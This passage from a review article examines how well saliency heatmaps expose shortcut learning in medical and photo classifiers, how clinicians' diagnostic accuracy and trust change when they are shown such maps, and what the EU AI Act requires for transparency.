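A workshop paper by the same three researchers tries to get some value out of expert outlines without ignoring the model. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2021), in *One Map Does Not Fit All*, worked with brain tumours, for which doctors compare several types of MRI scan of the same patient. They first measured how much the model's accuracy depended on each type, using Shapley values. They then weighted the overlap scores accordingly:

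$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_m \phi_m E_m}{\sum_m \phi_m}$$

where $\phi_m$ is the importance of scan type $m$ and $E_m$ is the share of that scan's highlighting inside the tumour. In one of their examples, the four importances were 1.00, 0.79, 0.12 and 0. If the shares inside the tumour were 40%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the score would be 0.26, and the 90% would count for nothing because the model did not use that type of scan.

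Jin and colleagues applied the score to 16 attribution methods. Most reflected which scan types mattered overall, but most did not consistently highlight the important features on each type. The weighting stops a map from gaining credit for looking good on a scan that the model does not use. Within a scan the model does use, the score still penalises a map for highlighting anything outside the tumour. Because the score rewards highlighting the tumour, a second version based the weights on the effect of removing only the tumour region from each scan. Context outside the tumour still earns no credit, however much the model relies on it.

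If a doctor only wants to know where the disease is, the outline is the right standard for judging a heatmap, because it doesn't matter what the classifier used. But then there is little reason to get the location from a classifier's heatmap. Arun and colleagues instead recommend a model trained to detect or outline the abnormality, which located abnormalities better in their tests and can be judged on location alone.

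## Shortcuts found in models trained for real use

Models trained on ordinary data also learn shortcuts that nobody planted, and researchers discover them afterwards, if at all. Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The table sorts the main cases by the heatmap's role in the discovery, since a heatmap that reveals an unsuspected cue has achieved more than one that illustrates a known problem.

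| Model | Cue it used | Part the heatmap played |
|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier, "horse" | A source tag in the corner | Exposed the cue |
| COVID-19 detector for X-rays | Left and right markers, patient's position | Suggested cues that edited images confirmed |
| Pneumonia detector for X-rays | The hospital | Suggested how a network could recognise it; other tests showed the reliance |
| Truck classifier | A logo | Suggested the cue; inserted logos confirmed it |
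| Hate-speech classifier | Names of social groups | Measured a bias that researchers already suspected |
| Photo classifier, "aeroplane" | Padding at the image's edge | People who looked through the maps missed it |
| Detector of factory defects | Very fine image detail | An ordinary map did not identify it |

### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but some of those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner of the picture. That corner contained a source tag, a line of text nobody had noticed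 before, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs and was distinctive of them.

The researchers then cut the tag out of the photographs, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the network's decision almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits were necessary to confirm that the classifier relied on the tag, because in the experiments with planted cues, a tag stood out even in the heatmaps of networks that did not use it.

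This is the best case for heatmaps, since test accuracy had not revealed the problem. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* explains, test images often contain the same misleading cues as the training images. The tag was also easy to find on a heatmap because it was small, visible and always in a similar place.

### X-rays from different hospitals

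In medicine, the first sign of a shortcut is often that a model does worse at a new hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

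Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, where that information is useless, the network managed only 0.805 and 0.733. Zech and colleagues then assembled sets of 20,000 patients that differed in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals:

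| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern is good evidence, independent of any heatmap, that the network used the hospital as a cue.

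The study's heatmaps explain a different network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its maps highlighted the corners of the X-ray and a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But many other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. On 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 cells in the map's grid were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

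The maps therefore show how a network could recognise the hospital, not what the pneumonia model did. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this distinction between encoding a cue and relying on it, and recommends manipulating the cue to establish reliance. Later accounts can blur the distinction. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) cites Zech and colleagues as finding that models can learn to detect pneumonia from text on X-rays, which the maps did not establish.

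In a study by Zech and colleagues, a network distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays at Mount Sinai without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted, a cue the researchers found only when they looked at the X-rays.

DeGrave and colleagues trained COVID-19 detectors the way published ones had been trained, taking X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from the NIH and 408 X-rays of patients with it from journal figures and websites. Every systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label. On X-rays from Spanish hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Using simpler networks did not help, nor did counting only patients whose X-rays a radiologist had judged to show the disease.

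After finding this drop, DeGrave and colleagues looked for its causes with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the left and right markers, the bottom corners or the diaphragm. The researchers tested the markers by swapping them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds far less. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

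A generator that converted negative X-rays into positive ones, and vice versa, changed the markers too. It also changed the haziness of the lungs, so a network could have learned some real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues infer that these signs account for only a minority of the performance, though they did not measure the share. Half of the performance did not carry over to new hospitals, and part of the rest may come from shortcuts that did. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex at any hospital, so a shortcut based on sex would still work wherever the disease is more common in the same sex.

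A model can therefore pass a test at a new hospital and still depend on a shortcut. Zech and colleagues note that the chest-tube shortcut may work at every hospital because all of them use the tubes.

The networks in this audit were reconstructions. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the researchers work, reports that several hospitals installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but that it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

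Two studies from 2025 report heatmaps that suggest shortcuts, but do not test whether the highlighted features affected the predictions. *Deep learning based dual stage model for accurate nasogastric tube positioning* describes a model that checks whether a feeding tube is in the right place. Its Grad-CAM maps sometimes highlighted text or the edges of the X-ray, and the paper says only that such features might influence the model. In *Development and evaluation of a deep learning system*, the maps of an eye-screening model mainly highlighted the eyelids. After another network removed the eyelids and similar artefacts, the maps highlighted the lesions more, which the paper takes as proof that the cleaning worked. But the maps could not highlight eyelids that had been removed, so this change does not show whether the eyelids had affected the diagnoses. Testing that would require comparing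 the diagnoses with and without eyelids.

Cleaning the images can also create a shortcut. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) traces one to the software step that removes the skull from a brain scan.

### Models trained without labels

Many developers now build classifiers on a foundation model, which has learned general-purpose representations of images without labels for any particular task. If the foundation model relies on a shortcut, every classifier built on it may inherit that shortcut. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 classifier trained on representations from PubMedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with captions. The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It made no false positives on the 45 NIH test images without COVID-19,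 but it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 images without COVID-19 (40%) from a second, more varied source.

A model like PubMedCLIP gives no diagnosis that an ordinary heatmap could explain. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore explained why it treats two images as similar. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is entry $k$ of the representation of image $x$, the similarity of two images is the sum of the products of their entries. The explanation, called BiLRP, combines the relevance maps in the same way:

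$$\mathrm{BiLRP} = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies each score in one map by each score in the other, giving a value for every pair of places, one in each image. For two pairs of X-rays with COVID-19, the similarity came from text annotations in both images of each pair. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the false alarms to this text. But the maps explain the similarity, not the classifier's diagnoses, so other differences between the two sources may have contributed.

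Their evidence for photographs is firmer. In CLIP, a general model of the same kind, two pictures of garbage trucks were similar partly because of a logo in the corner. Earlier research had reported this cue in models trained with labels. When the researchers put the logo on every truck picture, so that it no longer distinguished the classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The accuracy of a comparable network trained with labels fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%. Removing the CLIP channels that respond most to text restored its accuracy on pictures with the logo to 85.0%.

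Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, responded to people in photographs of fish and hardly at all to the fish. On a subset of pictures that all included a person, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the training method more than to the data. Both models learn to match different crops of the same picture, and they can often do so using only a person in the centre.

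### Correcting a hate-speech classifier

The previous models used context they should have ignored, but a hate speech classifier can also fail by ignoring context it needs. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, a text transformer, on posts from the social network Gab. The model classified a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred between black Africans as hate speech, apparently because of the word "black".

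Earlier studies had reported such oversensitivity, and the weights of a simple linear classifier gave the researchers a list of 25 group names to examine. To measure the effect in BERT, they applied a form of occlusion to the hate score $s$, hiding one phrase $p$ at a time:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus p)\big]$$

The score is averaged over versions of the text in which a language model has replaced the words near the phrase, so it reflects the phrase's own effect, largely independent of the words around it. Several group names were among the 20 words with the highest average scores.

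Kennedy and colleagues then trained BERT again with a penalty, $\alpha$ times the sum of $\phi(w)^2$ over the group names in each text. This penalizes reactions to a name by itself, but not to the name in combination with other words. They tested each version on 12,500 New York Times articles that contain the group names and that they assumed contained no hate speech outside quotations. The table also gives the F1 score on Gab posts, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that are flagged.

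| Version of BERT | F1 on Gab posts | Articles correctly left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Group names deleted from every text | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Weak penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Strong penalty ($\alpha = 1$) | 66.7 | 90.1% |

The strong penalty cut false alarms from 22% of articles to 10%, with little loss on Gab. Deleting the names worked about as well on the articles but made the classifier worse at finding hate speech, because the names matter when they appear in a hateful context. The penalty also lowered the names' importance scores, but it was designed to do that, so the articles are the independent test. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected classifier still cannot reason across sentences, for instance when a post quotes an insult and then endorses it.

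### Shortcuts that the maps missed

People can miss a cue that appears in the heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through maps for all 20 classes in their photo collection and found nothing wrong with the neural network. They then used a program called SpRAy, which sorts many heatmaps into groups with similar patterns so that a person needs to examine only the groups. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted the padding added to make pictures square. In aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and changing it strongly affected the network's output.

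*RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts have to review large sets of maps by hand to find shortcuts this way. If a cue affects a share $q$ of the images, the chance that a random sample of $n$ maps includes at least one example is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If a tag appears on a fifth of the images, a viewer who checks ten randomly chosen maps has an 89% chance of seeing at least one image with the tag. For a cue on one image in a hundred, that chance falls below 10%, and the viewer would need about 300 maps to reach 95%. The viewer must also recognise the highlighted cue as a fault.

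Some cues have no location for a map to highlight. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a detector of factory defects that compares each photograph of a product with photographs of sound ones. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defect, along with scattered parts of the background. The researchers had to split the explanation by fineness of detail to find that this background contribution came mainly from the finest patterns in the image. They then shrank the photographs with software that produces higher-quality images and smooths such patterns away. The share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring every input largely prevented this increase.

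Chest X-rays contain similar cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained networks to detect specific differences between images with and without COVID-19. In COVIDx, a widely available collection, the two groups differed in sharpness and contrast. A model could use these differences, although the finding doesn't show that any given model did. If a model did use them, its heatmap might still highlight the lungs and look sensible.

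Something like this may have happened in Bassi and Attux's study, *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*. The heatmaps of their COVID-19 classifier matched the areas radiologists considered important, but their experiments revealed a bias in the data. One of their networks first outlined the lungs, which would tend to keep the highlighting there whatever the classifier responded to.

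Removing the evidence a model is supposed to use can reveal a shortcut without a heatmap. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites one study in which hiding the lungs made no difference to the performance of some COVID-19 models, and another in which a model identified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of recorded speech. Both tests show that the models could perform well without the intended evidence, but they don't identify what the models used instead.

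### Why the cases give no detection rate

Published cases cannot show what proportion of shortcuts heatmaps reveal. A striking heatmap makes a good paper, and several of the best-known cases come from researchers demonstrating an explanation method. Shortcuts that no heatmap or other test has revealed are missing from the literature. The following invented numbers show how large the distortion could be.

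| How the shortcut came to light (invented figures) | Shortcuts | Published cases |
|---|---|---|
| With a heatmap | 30 | 24 |
| In some other way | 20 | 6 |
| Not discovered | 50 | 0 |

Maps revealed 30% of the shortcuts, but in the published cases they revealed 24 out of 30, or 80%. The literature can also overrepresent failures, because critics of heatmaps have a reason to publish them. False alarms are likely to go unpublished, such as when a hospital investigates a highlighted marker and finds that the model ignores it, so the published cases do not show how often a suspicious map is wrong.

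*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) comes closer to a systematic count. It compared heatmaps with outlined defects and found that every detector it examined used shortcuts in at least some cases. That indicates how common the problem may be among such detectors, but the count is based on the heatmaps, so it leaves out any shortcuts they did not show.

The cases also come from a narrow range of applications, mainly medical images and public collections of photographs and posts, which outside researchers can download and study. None involves driving or surveillance, so they don't show how well heatmaps would reveal a shortcut in a pedestrian detector or a weapons alarm.

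To estimate how often heatmaps reveal shortcuts, researchers would have to choose a set of working models before anyone knew their faults. One team would look for shortcuts using only heatmaps, while another edited the images and tested the models at new sites. They would then have to publish every result, including results for models in which neither team found a shortcut.

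## What people do when shown heatmaps

A useful heatmap would help a doctor accept a model's correct diagnoses and reject its wrong ones. But a heatmap could make wrong diagnoses more convincing, which leads to over-reliance (also called automation bias), or it could lead the doctor to reject correct ones. Perturbation tests and localization scores can't show which of these happens, because they don't measure anyone's decisions. Researchers have to show the maps to people and record what they decide, and how useful the experiment is depends heavily on what it compares.

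### The comparison that isolates a heatmap

The clearest experiment gives two groups of readers the same cases and predictions, but shows the heatmap to only one group. If readers are assigned to the groups at random, a difference in their decisions beyond what chance would produce comes from the heatmap.

Many studies instead compare readers who have no help with readers who have a prediction and a map. In *CheXaid* (2020), 13 clinicians looked for tuberculosis on 114 chest X-rays of patients with HIV. Each clinician read half of the cases with help from a model and half without, and the researchers randomised the split and the order. This controlled well for tiredness and differences in difficulty. However, the help always combined the model's estimate of how likely tuberculosis was with highlighted regions of the X-ray, so the estimate alone could explain any improvement.

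The results also need to be separate for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. If the model is right in a share $p$ of cases, the map's overall effect on readers' accuracy is

$$\Delta = p\,\Delta_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose a map makes every prediction more persuasive, so that users' accuracy rises by 3 percentage points on cases the model gets right and falls by 10 on cases it gets wrong. Overall, the map then raises users' accuracy by about 2.4 points if the model is right 95% of the time, but lowers it by 2.2 points if the model is right 60% of the time. A trial with a good model could therefore make a harmful feature look helpful.

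Some studies include no cases where the advice is wrong. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), physicians read eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, with or without an annotation marking where the condition could be seen. This design isolates the effect of the annotation, but all the advice was correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) has the same limitation and acknowledges it. A reader who accepted all the advice without thinking would get every case right, so these experiments cannot distinguish better understanding from blind agreement.

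Cases the model gets wrong are hard to study because good models produce few of them. A random sample of 100 cases from a model that is 95% accurate contains about five errors. Researchers can add more, but readers who see many errors may become warier than they would be in a hospital. If researchers report the effects of heatmaps separately for correct and incorrect predictions, a hospital can weight them by its own model's error rate, though this assumes that readers behave the same way at the study's error rate as at the hospital's.

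### When the map points to irrelevant context

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, used a similar design and also tested whether people notice a map that highlights the wrong evidence. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause.

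The clinicians saw two cases without AI, to measure how well they did unaided. Six more cases included a model's predictions, three cases with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. Clinicians were randomly assigned to receive these predictions with explanations (226 clinicians) or without them (231).

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. The heatmaps used to explain the biased models' predictions highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These heatmaps therefore gave the clinicians a reason to doubt the predictions, which the maps in the medical audits often failed to do.

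Unaided, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how this changed with each kind of help.

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

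With the standard model, clinicians who had heatmaps gained 1.5 points more than those without them. The two intervals overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence that the maps helped.

With the biased model, heatmaps reduced the loss of accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, though the interval includes both a slightly larger loss and a recovery of more than half of it. The best estimate is that clinicians with a heatmap were still about 9 points less accurate than with no AI. A hospital that relied on heatmaps to protect patients from such a model would be taking a serious risk.

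Jabbour says in the university's account that a clinician has to understand both "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". In the bone density example, the clinician has to notice that the colour lies on bone, remember that bones become less dense with age, infer that the model is using age to predict pneumonia, and then discount the prediction. The heatmap shows only the location. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that patient demographics could systematically bias a model. People who don't know this are unlikely to recognise the bias from colour on a rib.

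These results may not apply to every reader. The participants were not radiologists, and each saw only three cases from a biased model. Staff who used such a model for months might notice that it kept highlighting bone. The experiment also separated standard from biased models, which is not quite the same as separating right from wrong predictions. A model that predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80 is right about some of them, and rejecting those predictions would be a mistake.

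Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, studied whether the form of an explanation matters. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each evaluated eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI assistant. Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* describes the study's two kinds of explanation. A local explanation pointed the physician to a specific area of the X-ray, as a heatmap does, and a global one gave more general reasoning and used similar images from earlier examinations.

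The type of explanation affected the physicians' diagnostic performance and their trust in the AI, even when they were unaware of the effect. Many studies ask people whether a heatmap influenced them, and this result suggests that people may not know. The experiment compared two explanations with each other, so it doesn't show whether either is better than the same advice with no explanation. The assistant was also simulated, so the experiment tested how physicians respond to a marked area, not whether a real heatmap describes a real model.

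### Reading the same scans twice

Some researchers have every reader assess each case without the map and then again with it. This needs fewer readers and removes differences in skill between groups, but readers also see each case twice, which could itself change their assessment.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) used this design with three radiologists and 912 images from lung scans. The radiologists assessed the images first without Grad-CAM and then with the heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, a drop from about 30 errors per radiologist to about one, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. Nady and colleagues attribute the improvement to the heatmaps.

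Seeing the images a second time could have produced some or all of this improvement. A radiologist who returns to an image may notice something they missed the first time, and will probably read it faster. Nady and colleagues do not mention a break between the readings, and no radiologist read the images twice without the maps, which would have helped measure the effect of repetition.

The radiologists may also have improved because they saw the model's prediction. Nady and colleagues describe a tool that displayed each scan next to its heatmap, but they do not say whether radiologists also saw the model's answer during the second reading. The final version of the model misclassified only seven of the 912 images in its test set, so anyone who copied its answers would have been right 99.2% of the time without looking at a heatmap. Copying alone would account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points gained.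 Even if the tool did not display the answer, a bright patch on a nodule could have revealed it.

All seven of those errors were missed cancers, so the experiment could not test whether a heatmap persuades radiologists to see cancer where there is none. Three radiologists reading seven misclassified images also produce only 21 readings, which is far too few to measure over-reliance. A test set of 912 images contained fewer independent cases than that number suggests, because the images came from just 24 patients, with 38 images each. In the labelled data, every image of a patient with cancer counts as cancerous, so a single judgement about a patient could determine the answers for all 38 images.

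Nady and colleagues could have separated these causes by showing the prediction in both readings and randomly choosing which images each radiologist read with the map first. A gap of several weeks between the readings would also have helped the radiologists forget the images.

An experiment with brain scans comes closer to separating the map from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans under three conditions in sequence:

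| Help given to the neurosurgeons | Accuracy | Gain over the previous condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | – |
| The model's prediction | 87.7% | 5.2 points |
| The prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap | 88.5% | 0.8 points |

Showing the prediction produced a significant improvement. Adding the heatmap gained one more correct answer in every 125 readings, which was not significant. The order was fixed here too, which favored the heatmap because the neurosurgeons had had more practice with the scans by the time they saw it. The tiny gain is therefore stronger evidence that the heatmap contributed little to overall accuracy. It could still combine a larger benefit when the prediction was correct with a loss when it was wrong.

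### A heatmap before the diagnosis

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones a model's heatmaps before its diagnosis. Radiographers take X-rays and, in the United Kingdom, some also interpret them. Each participant received three of 21 examinations of the arm or hand and said whether each image showed a pathology, such as a fracture. They answered again after viewing a Grad-CAM heatmap. At the end of each examination, they learned whether the model had found a pathology and how confident it was, and gave a final answer.

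The model was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations, so the experiment contains far more wrong advice than most experiments do. The table gives the participants' average accuracy at each stage.

| Examinations | Before any AI | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
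| Pathology present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

When the model was right, the heatmap did not change accuracy on average, and almost all the improvement came after the diagnosis was shown. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell by 3.5 points after the heatmap and by a further 1.3 after the diagnosis. These falls were not statistically significant, though the fall after the heatmap was significant for examinations with a pathology. Rainey and colleagues write that the heatmap lowered accuracy on all occasions, but this overstates their results, since accuracy did not change when the model was right and rose very slightly overall.

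The heatmaps may have had so little effect partly because people saw them without the diagnosis and could not tell which prediction they explained. A bright patch on a wrist might mark a suspected fracture or the area the model used to classify the bone as sound.

For the same reason, the experiment cannot show what a heatmap adds when the diagnosis is visible, which is how a hospital would normally use a heatmap. Measuring that would require a group who received the diagnosis without seeing the heatmap. Participants also received the diagnosis after they had looked at all the images again, and it applied to the whole examination, while each heatmap applied to a single image. These differences may explain some of the improvement at the last stage.

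Students were more easily influenced than qualified radiographers. They reported changing their minds after 23.5% of the heatmaps, compared with 14.3% for radiographers, and after 32.7% of the diagnoses, compared with 19.3%. Prinster and colleagues' findings are a reason for caution about such self-reports, but students' accuracy also fell more when the model was wrong, by 9.6 points from the first stage to the last, compared with 4.3 for radiographers.

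Viewing conditions were also poor. About 43% of the participants used a mobile phone and only 3% used a diagnostic display, which may explain why their unaided accuracy was barely better than chance. People who can't see a fracture clearly have more reason to follow the AI, so the effects could be smaller in a clinic.

### Why accuracy, trust and satisfaction diverge

Rainey and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust in AI from 0 to 5. Average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers, even though both groups had become more accurate overall. Some participants dropped out before the last rating, which may have affected the averages. Still, lower trust was sensible because the model was wrong almost half of the time.

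Accuracy measures whether people reach the right answer, trust is their willingness to depend on the model, and satisfaction includes how well they feel they understand it. A heatmap that looks sensible can raise trust and satisfaction without changing any decisions, while one that exposes a fault can lower both and still prevent a mistake. To learn whether trust is appropriate, researchers need to compare trust in the model's right outputs with trust in its wrong ones, because an average over all outputs combines the two.

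Reviews of the literature find no consistent effect on either accuracy or trust. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) covers 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance:

| Outcome | Increased | No effect | Decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (13 studies) | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Trust and related attitudes (10 studies) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

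These counts include all kinds of explanations, not just heatmaps, and give small and large studies equal weight. According to the review, some of the decreases in trust occurred when the advice being explained was incorrect, which is when a good explanation should reduce trust.

Another review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024), found a positive association between explanations and trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. In one of them, 70% of participating pathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust. Judging whether that increase was a good thing requires knowing how often the model was right.

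Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, measured people's attitudes, their abilities and the maps' mathematical scores in one study. They randomly assigned 166 information technology graduates to see maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backprop. Among other tasks, participants used the maps to estimate how accurate an image classifier was. People who understand a classifier should be able to predict when it will succeed, so this tests understanding more objectively than a questionnaire does.

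The three kinds of measure gave different results. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Grad-CAM improved people's ability to judge the classifier the most, but Guided Backprop scored best on the mathematical measures, which covered faithfulness, robustness, simplicity and overlap with the object. Guided Backprop had also failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights. A developer who chose a method by its mathematical scores would have picked maps that helped users less and may reveal little about the model. But every participant saw a map, so the results do not establish whether even Grad-CAM was better than no map.

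Kares and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Grad-CAM helped people predict the answers of one classifier but not of two others. A benefit found with one model may therefore not hold for another.

Interviews with clinicians suggest that heatmaps gain people's confidence when they seem plausible. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) studied radiologists who used AI to work out how far a cancer had spread. Explanations that highlighted image features increased their confidence when the highlighting matched what they had observed themselves, and decreased it when the highlighting exposed an error.

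The same explanations helped the radiologists check individual lesions, but not how the system had arrived at a stage. To assign a stage, the system has to combine findings from different parts of the body, and highlighting cannot show how it combines them.

Surgeons face a related problem at the borders between structures. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surveyed 47 neurosurgeons about software that outlines important anatomy during pituitary surgery. The operation takes place very close to vital nerves and blood vessels. The surgeons saw a single still frame with an AI outline and rated five additions to it, in random order, on a five-point scale:

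| Addition to the outline | Purpose | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | Colours each place by how sure the AI is | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | Gives a percentage for each structure | 4.08 |
| Scene similarity score | Compares the scene with the training images | 3.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | Displays two similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | Colours the regions most important to the AI | 3.62 |

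The saliency map had the lowest rating. The surgeons also ranked the displays by preference and did not place it significantly above the plain outline. One surgeon complained that it focused on the most obvious boundaries and "less on the neighbouring or transitional areas, which are the most dangerous". Another objected that it showed where the AI was looking but not whether the AI was confident.

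Khan and colleagues drew all the displays by hand with graphics software, so the first complaint is not evidence that any model's saliency maps leave out important context. They quote only one surgeon on the neighbouring tissue, as an example of a wider theme that the AI's focus did not match clinical priorities. A single researcher identified the themes.

The comment is more useful as a description of what surgeons need, which is to know where the outline might be wrong, especially beside an artery. A saliency map shows which parts of the image influenced the prediction. If a model recognised the artery from its bright centre, a faithful saliency map would leave the dangerous border dark. A certainty map could highlight that border because it marks where the model's prediction is uncertain, whatever evidence the model used. However, a model can be confident and wrong, and some surgeons thought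 that a coloured overlay would clutter their view during an operation.

The survey also measured only preferences, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that people can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood. A test of safety would use computed maps and include scenes where the AI misplaces an artery's border. The researchers would record whether surgeons who can see the map stop before the border more often than surgeons who see only the outline.

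## Legal duties and the dispute over heatmaps

Regulators decide what a manufacturer has to supply and what a patient may ask for. The main rules in the European Union and the United States require information that lets people interpret, overrule or challenge an output. They don't require a heatmap, which can provide only part of that information.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Most duties in the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Annex I covers products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometric identification and decisions about public benefits. The Act also distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market, from the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it.

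Under Article 13, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it and, where applicable, a description of the system's own means of explaining its output. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an unofficial guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as a direct source of this last kind of information. That is reasonable for a faithful heatmap whose colours the provider has explained, but an unfaithful one makes the output harder to interpret. Even a faithful heatmap leaves most of the duty unmet. For example, a provider that knows its collapsed-lung model misses more cases in patients without a chest tube must disclose this in the instructions, whatever the heatmap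 shows.

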